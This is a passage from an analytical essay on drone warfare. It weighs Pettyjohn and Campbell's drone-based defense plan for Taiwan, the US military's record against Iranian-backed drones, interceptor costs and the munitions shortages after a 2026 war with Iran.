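On the beaches, mines would block the exits while small drones attacked the infantry and antitank missiles hit the vehicles. Pettyjohn and Campbell would hold back artillery because shells could set off the mines and open a path. This is an exception to Pettyjohn's 2024 argument that drones are most effective when used with artillery.

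### Why the drones need autonomy

China would try to jam GPS and radio links from the start, so Taiwanese operators could not count on steering a drone 80 km out to sea or telling it which ship carried the troops. Each weapon would instead navigate on its own to a set area and attack any ship its sensors found there. Pettyjohn had made a similar case to a CNAS panel in 2024, saying that attack drones "don't have to reach back to get targeting coordinates" because ships have distinctive signatures.

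Close to shore, lock-on software like Ukraine's would probably be enough. The open sea is harder because the camera-based systems common in Ukraine navigate by terrain, which the sea lacks. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect drones in the outer layer to need small radar seekers, but they don't estimate what the seekers would cost.

That cost matters because drones that attack any ship will waste many of their strikes. China would probably surround its troopships with militia boats carrying radar reflectors and false heat sources. Pettyjohn and Campbell accept the waste, but it makes sense only if the drones are still cheap with a seeker installed.

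They also estimate the results of one mixed raid in the outer layer by multiplying the number of weapons by four assumed probabilities. The costs in the last row use the Shahed's price and their figure of $1.4 million for a Harpoon antiship missile.

| | Attack drones | Harpoon missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon works | 50% | 90% |
| It gets through and hits | 50% | 50% |
| The ship is a new target | 50% | 50% |
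| The hit disables or sinks it | 20% | 70% |
| Number fired | 100 | 50 |
| Ships damaged | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Cost of the weapons | $2–3 million | $70 million |

The drones cost about $1 million per damaged ship and the missiles about $9 million. These figures generously assume that a slow propeller drone is as likely to get through as a cruise missile. Even if only one drone in ten got through, the drones would cost about $5 million per damaged ship. The calculation also treats each weapon separately, so it leaves out the main benefit Pettyjohn and Campbell expect from mixing them, which is that drones distract the defenders and use up interceptors before the missiles arrive.

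Even so, the missiles do three-quarters of the damage, which supports Pettyjohn's view that drones supplement older weapons. But the missiles would run out. Washington approved the sale of 400 ground-launched Harpoons to Taiwan in 2020, enough for eight such raids, and China has more than 140 major surface warships.

Chinese officials have mocked the American version of the plan, and a defense ministry spokesman said its supporters should prepare to "burn in hell". But *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026) found that many Chinese military experts take it seriously. They suggest countering it with lasers on ships, better electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines. Lasers could weaken Pettyjohn and Campbell's version the most, because its outer layer depends partly on ships running out of interceptors, and a laser can keep firing as long as it has power.

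### Whether Taiwan could carry it out

Taiwan's government wants its factories to make 180,000 drones a year by 2028, roughly twenty times what they can make now. It missed an earlier target of buying 3,200 military drones by mid-2024.

Political disputes have slowed funding for Taiwan's drones. In May 2026 the opposition-controlled legislature removed domestic drones from President Lai Ching-te's special defense budget. In June the cabinet requested $6.6 billion for up to 208,200 attack drones, 1,446 reconnaissance drones and 1,320 drone boats, according to Lariosa (2026) in *Taiwan Budget Calls for $6.6B for Attack Drones, Unmanned Surface Vessels*. That averages about $31,000 each, including the boats. In August the legislature passed the opposition's bill instead, which left the six-year plan uncertain, according to Chuang (2026) in *Taiwan drone bill dispute leaves NT$240 billion procurement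 plan in limbo*. The new law sets a larger total, about $7.5 billion, but the legislature has to approve the money again every year. A Taiwanese company deciding whether to build a factory now faces much the same uncertainty about funding as an American one waiting for Congress. In September the cabinet sought $4.59 billion for drones and missiles in a supplementary 2026 budget, according to Singsit (2026) in *Taiwan seeks $4.6bn supplementary defence budget for drones, missiles*.

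Parts and software are also a problem. Avoiding Chinese suppliers raises costs, and Taiwanese and Polish industry groups agreed in December 2025 to build a supply chain without them. Kessler thinks Taiwan will probably have to keep relying on Western software for its military drones, and restrictions on flight testing make it harder for Taiwan to develop its own. Taiwan would then depend on foreign companies for the autonomy the plan needs to work under jamming, although Pettyjohn and Campbell designed the plan to make Taiwan self-sufficient.

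Some of what Taiwan is buying doesn't fit the plan. Pettyjohn and Campbell want drone boats with a range of about 750 km, which could start from the east coast and approach the fleet from several sides. The navy's contract requires only 44 km, barely enough to reach the outer layer by the shortest route. *The Black Sea Blueprint for Taiwan*, a study by Ukraine's Snake Island Institute, estimates that the Chinese could destroy more than half of a wave of drones before it arrived, so Taiwan would need thousands of boats.

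Training is also behind. The military's drone center in Tainan mostly teaches the basic operation of small drones. Based on the limited public information, Pettyjohn and Campbell judge that commanders still see drones mainly as tools for scouting or for short-range attacks on troops and vehicles. They propose regular "drone labs" in which soldiers, conscripts and engineers would test new tactics together.

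Wes Hutto, who teaches strategy at a U.S. Air Force school, calls the plan "creative and brilliant" as an operation but thinks it is politically unworkable. He argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that Taiwan buys fighters and submarines partly to look like a sovereign state, and that its military is unlikely to give them up for drones. Taiwan's main parties also disagree about whether China is a threat. He cites survey research in which Taiwanese who lacked confidence in their defenses were less willing to fight, especially if they doubted that American troops would come. A plan that assumes the United States may stay away could therefore weaken the willingness to fight that it depends on.

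The events of 2026 only partly support Hutto. In May legislators cut the drones and kept the American weapons, as he would have predicted. But the opposition then passed its own drone bill, and Kessler traces the dispute largely to concerns about oversight and favoritism in contracts, which are easier to settle than a disagreement about what an army is for. Hutto's alternative is a firm American commitment, with the resources to field the drones. That would ease the shortage of money, but any drones not already on Taiwan when war began would have to come from Guam or the Philippines.

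In *Hellscape Taiwan* (2026), a shorter version of their argument, Pettyjohn and Campbell acknowledge that the plan suits only a large-scale invasion. China could instead blockade the island with ships well over 80 km away, out of range of most of the weapons in the plan. In a survey Kessler cites, most of the American and Taiwanese experts doubted that Taiwan could resist a blockade for more than three months with little or no American help.

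## The Middle East: drone defense, the Iran war and the limits of affordable mass

Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan for Taiwan counts on Chinese warships using up their interceptors on cheap drones. Since October 2023, drone attacks by Iran and the groups it arms have put American forces in much the same position. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025) examines the first year and a half of these attacks and the Pentagon's purchases over the previous decade. Pettyjohn and Campbell found that the Pentagon had started buying weapons designed to stop small drones, but far too few. They left out large drones such as the Reaper, which ordinary air defenses can shoot down.

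### What the Pentagon bought

Obviant, a data firm, supported the budget analysis. It counts any weapon or sensor that could be useful against a drone, including Patriot missiles that the Army buys mainly to stop aircraft and ballistic missiles. The figures are in 2025 dollars where they are totals:

| Year | Spending | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $4.8 billion | Purchases of all usable weapons, mostly Patriot and older radars |
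| 2018 | over $11 billion | The same plus research, including $2 billion for Patriot and $1.3 billion for the Navy's SM-3 interceptor |
| 2019 | $302 million | Army purchases against small drones only |
| 2020–21 | about $70 million | The same |
| 2022 | $760 million | Army spending against small drones |
| 2025 | about $7.4 billion | All usable weapons (planned) |

Pettyjohn and Campbell say funding for drone defense more than doubled between 2015 and 2025, but their own figures show a rise of about half, and the 2015 figure leaves out research. The Army figures show that funding rose after the Islamic State made more than 120 drone attacks in two days at Mosul in October 2016. It dried up when the attacks on American troops subsided, and returned after Russia invaded Ukraine.

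The Army's main purchase was the Coyote, a small jet-powered interceptor that it had sent to the Middle East in 2017. It bought only 172 in 2022 and 203 in 2023. The military services spent $3.3 billion over ten years on lasers and microwave weapons, but none had reached full operational use by September 2025. The Army sent four lasers to the Middle East in 2024, where soldiers found them cumbersome and ineffective.

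### The combat record, 2023–2025

After the war between Israel and Hamas began, Iranian-backed militias attacked 13 American bases in Iraq, Syria and Jordan more than 170 times. An Army brigade from the 10th Mountain Division defended eight bases and shot down 93 of about 115 drones, or 80 percent, between October 18, 2023, and February 7, 2024. Most of the soldiers doing the shooting were not air defense specialists.

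Soldiers had between 30 seconds and two minutes to detect a drone, decide that it was hostile and fire. The drones flew programmed routes, so they had no radio link to jam. Some flew less than 100 feet above the ground, and the militias sent some along the corridors that American aircraft used for landing. Most of the radars had a range of only four miles. The rules also required soldiers to identify a drone by sight or by its electronic signature, and one soldier said that anyone who waited to see it on camera would watch it "all the way to the crash".

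So the brigade changed the rule to let crews fire at any object flying toward the base at the speed and height of a known enemy drone, in airspace closed to American aircraft. The defenders at al-Asad, an air base in Iraq on flat ground with radars that had a 12-mile range, stopped 39 drones in a row.

The brigade's record is impressive but is little evidence of how it would handle a larger attack. The drones usually came one or two at a time, and the biggest attack was five Shahed-136s arriving 15 minutes apart. Even so, the brigade had to move its few Coyotes between bases almost daily. All the prototype weapons it tried in combat failed, although they had easily defeated imitation enemy drones in tests at home.

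On January 28, 2024, a single drone killed three American soldiers and injured 40 at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. The radar had detected the drone, but according to the Army's investigation, the crew dismissed the signal as too slow, too far away or "possibly birds or trash". Nobody decided to fire an interceptor, so having more of them would not have helped.

Between November 2023 and January 2025, U.S. forces at sea shot down an estimated 480 drones launched by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed group that controls parts of Yemen. The Houthis damaged commercial ships but no American warship. The Navy fired 240 air defense missiles worth over $1 billion, and the Navy secretary called the remaining stocks "dangerously low".

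Crews found cheaper methods. A sailor on the destroyer USS Mason tried shooting drones with the ship's 5-inch gun, and Air Force F-16s began using guided rockets. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* reports that the Navy used fewer of its expensive interceptors as it got better at this. But defense alone did not end the attacks, and the May 2025 ceasefire came after a bombing campaign against more than 1,000 targets in Yemen.

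### A $35,000 drone and a $4 million interceptor

Pettyjohn and Campbell put the price of a Shahed-136 at $20,000 to $50,000. The last column compares their interceptor prices with the midpoint, $35,000:

| Interceptor | Price | Multiple of the drone's price |
|---|---|---|
| One-second burst of 20mm shells | $4,000–6,000 | 0.1–0.2 |
| APKWS II guided rocket | $24,900 | 0.7 |
| Coyote | $126,500 | 3.6 |
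| Stinger missile | $480,000 | 14 |
| Patriot PAC-3 missile | $4.2 million | 120 |
| SM-6 naval missile | $5.95 million | 170 |

This measure makes firing a PAC-3 at a Shahed a terrible trade, but it leaves out what the drone would have hit. If a drone has a 50 percent chance of hitting its target when nobody shoots at it, and an interceptor stops it 80 percent of the time, firing prevents a hit in four cases out of ten. At those odds, a Coyote is worth its price if the hit would do more than about $316,000 in damage, and a PAC-3 if it would do more than about $10.5 million. A fighter jet is worth far more than either amount, and nobody defending a barracks would hesitate over the price. Navy leaders have said much the same about ships and sailors.

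The calculation works for one drone but fails when the defender expects hundreds more and can't replace the interceptors it fires, because a PAC-3 used on a drone won't be available to stop a ballistic missile next week. Cheap attack drones are most useful against a defender in that position, even if every one of them is shot down.

### Layered defense

Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend defending against drones in layers, because they don't think any single weapon is enough. Fighters and long-range missiles would engage first, then short-range interceptors, guns and jammers, and finally microwave weapons. Bunkers, nets and hardened aircraft shelters would limit the damage from any drone that gets through.

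If one layer of defense stops 80 percent of 100 drones, 20 get through, while three layers that each stop 70 percent let through about three. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but they often share a radar or a crew, and at Tower 22 one mistaken judgment disabled every layer.

Guns and cheap rockets are the part of this plan the Pentagon could buy immediately. Pettyjohn and Campbell want many more guided rockets, as well as shells that burst near a drone so that a near miss can bring it down. They also suggest that the Navy reconsider firing its longest-range missile first. Ukraine does the reverse. It sends trucks with machine guns against Shaheds and keeps its Patriots for faster missiles or whatever gets past the trucks. A ship that waits for a drone to come within gun range saves a missile worth millions, but gives up its chance of a second or third shot. Pettyjohn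 and Campbell ask for more analysis before the Navy makes the change.

High-power microwaves destroy a drone's electronics, and one pulse can bring down many small drones at once, while a laser has to hold its beam on each drone in turn. But microwave weapons reach only a few kilometers, can damage friendly electronics and leave no time for another attempt if they fail. China could also harden some of its drones against them. Since 2022 the Army has spent about $80 million on microwave weapons, compared with about $1.7 billion on all directed energy research since 2015, most of it for lasers.

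The main argument for AI is that it would save time. In the Middle East, soldiers sometimes had to work through 14 menus and clicks before firing, while watching separate screens for separate weapons. Pettyjohn and Campbell want software that combines data from radars, cameras and microphones, identifies drones and recommends which weapon should engage each one. In the Red Sea, U.S. forces already used the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled program that merges data from ships and aircraft, but it gave commanders a delayed picture.

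Software that kept tracking the object at Tower 22 might have saved lives, but it could also make a wrong decision quickly. Friendly fire brought down one of the three F/A-18s that the Navy lost during the Red Sea campaign. Pettyjohn and Campbell don't say what error rate a commander should accept in return for speed.

### Chinese drones in the exercise

The CNAS team studied a harder case in a tabletop exercise set 42 days into a war over Taiwan, when both sides had used up most of their best long-range missiles and interceptors. Three teams of players planned American defenses against six scripted attacks. The smallest attack used 18 propeller drones in three salvos, and the largest used an autonomous swarm of about 220 FPV drones launched from boats.

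On Yonaguni, a Japanese island of less than 11 square miles, the Marines' positions could protect one another and had ample defenses against the first two attacks. On Mindanao, in the Philippines, the air bases were about 100 miles apart, so each needed its own sensors, guns and interceptors, and the players did not have enough. American plans for the Pacific rely on spreading forces out so that China can't destroy them together, but this also creates more places that need drone defenses.

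The team scripted the attacks and estimated the ranges of its imagined Chinese drones, so the exercise can't show how often such a defense would fail. But the problem on Mindanao doesn't depend on those choices. Most drone defenses reach only a few miles, and bringing more interceptors to scattered bases would be much harder under Chinese attack than it was in Iraq.

### The war with Iran

In February, Small Wars Journal's *America Isn’t Ready for a Drone War* (2026) summarized an article in which Pettyjohn and Campbell argued that U.S. forces still lacked the defenses, doctrine and urgency to counter drones. Five days later, on February 28, the United States attacked Iran.

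Pettyjohn and her CNAS colleague Philip Sheers assessed the early fighting in March. American and allied defenses had done well so far, but the two warned against taking too much comfort from this, because China's missile forces are far larger and more sophisticated than Iran's (CNAS, 2026). The Army was using up Coyotes faster than companies could supply them. Iran was attacking civilian as well as military targets, and every important site needed its own defenses.

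Heavy use and low purchases explain the shortage. Iran fired about 4,000 Shaheds and 1,200 ballistic missiles at the Gulf states, according to The American Mind's *How the U.S. Can Restore Its Arsenal*, which also cites a Bloomberg report that the defenders used at least 2,400 interceptors. The Army had bought 375 Coyote interceptors in 2022 and 2023 combined. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* describes Iran's strategy as keeping up steady pressure until the defenders run out. Production rates favor that strategy because enemies can build drones faster than the United States can build missiles, as Reason's *America Spent a Fortune Shooting Down Cheap Drones* (2026) points out.

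JINSA (2026), a Washington think tank that specializes in U.S. and Israeli security, estimated what American forces had fired:

| Missile | Use | Number fired | Share of prewar stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 | Stopping missiles and aircraft | about 1,200 | 52% |
| THAAD | Stopping ballistic missiles | about 200 | 52% |
| JASSM-ER | Striking land targets from aircraft | about 1,100 | 42% |
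| Tomahawk | Striking land targets from ships | about 850 | 27% |

The Pentagon moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, and a shortage of interceptors reportedly led President Trump to call off a major attack in July, according to CFR's *The U.S. Munitions Crisis*. In May the acting Navy secretary told Congress that the United States was pausing arms sales to Taiwan to preserve munitions for the Iran war. A few days later Hegseth denied any connection between the pause and the war.

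The picture has since become more mixed. In *Munition Inventories*, a CSIS update published in November, Park (2026) finds some stocks in good shape and a few critically short, as Trump considers resuming the war.

### Why missiles take years to replace

Over the past decade the Pentagon ordered an average of 86 Tomahawks a year, according to CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. At that rate, replacing the 850 it fired would take almost ten years. Foreign Policy's *The Pentagon Isn't Buying Enough Ammo* had already warned in 2024 that production did not match the intensity of modern war, after the Pentagon asked for $1.2 billion less for its main precision weapons than the year before.

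Schneider notes in *America's Systemic Munitions Shortfall* that the government signed a seven-year, $22.9 billion contract with Raytheon in August 2026 to raise Tomahawk production from about 60 a year to more than 1,000. The contract can't raise output immediately. Pettyjohn and Sheers argued in March that small suppliers limit production and that an increase takes 12 to 18 months. A missile plant can't finish more missiles than it has rocket motors, and some parts come from only one company. If that company has to install machines and train workers before it can make more parts, extra money for Raytheon changes little in the meantime.

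CSIS's *Last Rounds?* adds that near-term deliveries will be low, whatever Congress now approves, because past orders were small. In CNAS's *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget*, Pettyjohn's colleague Carlton Haelig similarly calls the 2027 budget necessary but insufficient.

### What affordable mass can replace

*Drones, Missiles, and the U.S. Munitions Shortage*, a September report by Sheers and Pettyjohn, examines whether affordable mass, meaning large numbers of cheap weapons, can relieve the missile shortage. One encouraging example had already come on the first day of the Iran war, when American forces used the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), a one-way attack drone that American engineers copied from the Shahed. The Pentagon had unveiled it only in December, according to *Iran’s Drone Advantage* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article reposted by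 QOSHE. By copying a working design, the Pentagon avoided many of the unnecessary features that Pettyjohn complains about. LUCAS's use in combat shows that it was available, but doesn't show that it hit many targets.

The strongest case for going further comes from the Council on Foreign Relations. In *Out of Ammo*, Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States has neither the weapons to deter China in the Western Pacific nor the factories to make them in time. They want Congress and the Pentagon to scale up "precise mass" in the near term, including sensors and supporting technology as well as drones. Their argument is largely about timing, since a cheap drone available soon is better than a Tomahawk that arrives in 2030, even if the Tomahawk may be the better weapon.

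Keating, in *Mass Drones to Save Missiles*, proposes using large numbers of long-range drones for much of the striking in the Pacific and a smaller stock of precision missiles for the targets that need them. This is close to Pettyjohn's view that cheap weapons should supplement expensive ones. Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026) is more skeptical and argues that drones are limited at long range and that the Pentagon should resist a drone-heavy strategy.

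Speed is another limit. A Shahed flies at about 115 miles an hour, so it would need three and a half hours to cover the 400 miles from the northern Philippines to the Taiwan Strait. A ship moving at 15 knots could travel 60 miles in that time. The Shahed also carries only 40 to 90 pounds of explosives, compared with about 1,000 pounds for a Tomahawk. The Shahed's payload is enough for a radar, a fuel tank or a parked aircraft, but not for a bunker.

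The limits are stricter for defense. Guns and guided rockets can spare Patriots only to the extent that crews have been firing Patriots at drones. They can't stop ballistic missiles, so having more of them would not have spared the 200 THAAD interceptors. Iran attacked with both drones and ballistic missiles, and defending against that combination takes both cheap and expensive interceptors.

Goncharuk (2026), in *Cheap Missiles, Not Drones, Will Win the Next Air War*, would spend the money on low-cost missiles instead, and the Pentagon is now buying these too. In May it announced agreements for 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* reports that the Pentagon has requested 1,000 missiles from a new family of affordable weapons for 2027 and more than 5,000 for 2028. Companies should deliver the first ones much sooner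 than the 34 months the Pentagon allows between a Tomahawk contract and the first delivery.

These are requests and plans, and the Pentagon's drone programs have missed similar targets. Even if all 1,000 of the 2027 missiles arrive, they will equal only about half the number of Tomahawks and JASSM-ERs that American forces fired at Iran. Experts interviewed in *There’s no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (Novelly and Williams, 2026) did not expect low-cost weapons to fix the shortage immediately. The shortage matters most for the weapons that let American forces attack from a safe distance. *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* (Fletcher, 2026) covers this concern in its account of a November CSIS study.

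The defense commentator Mike Benitez objects that "affordable mass" has no agreed standard for what counts as affordable. At $126,500, a Coyote is cheap compared with a Stinger but expensive compared with the Shahed it destroys, and Pettyjohn and Campbell consider it too expensive to be the only solution. Without a standard, the Pentagon can let the price of a low-cost missile creep up and still call it affordable.
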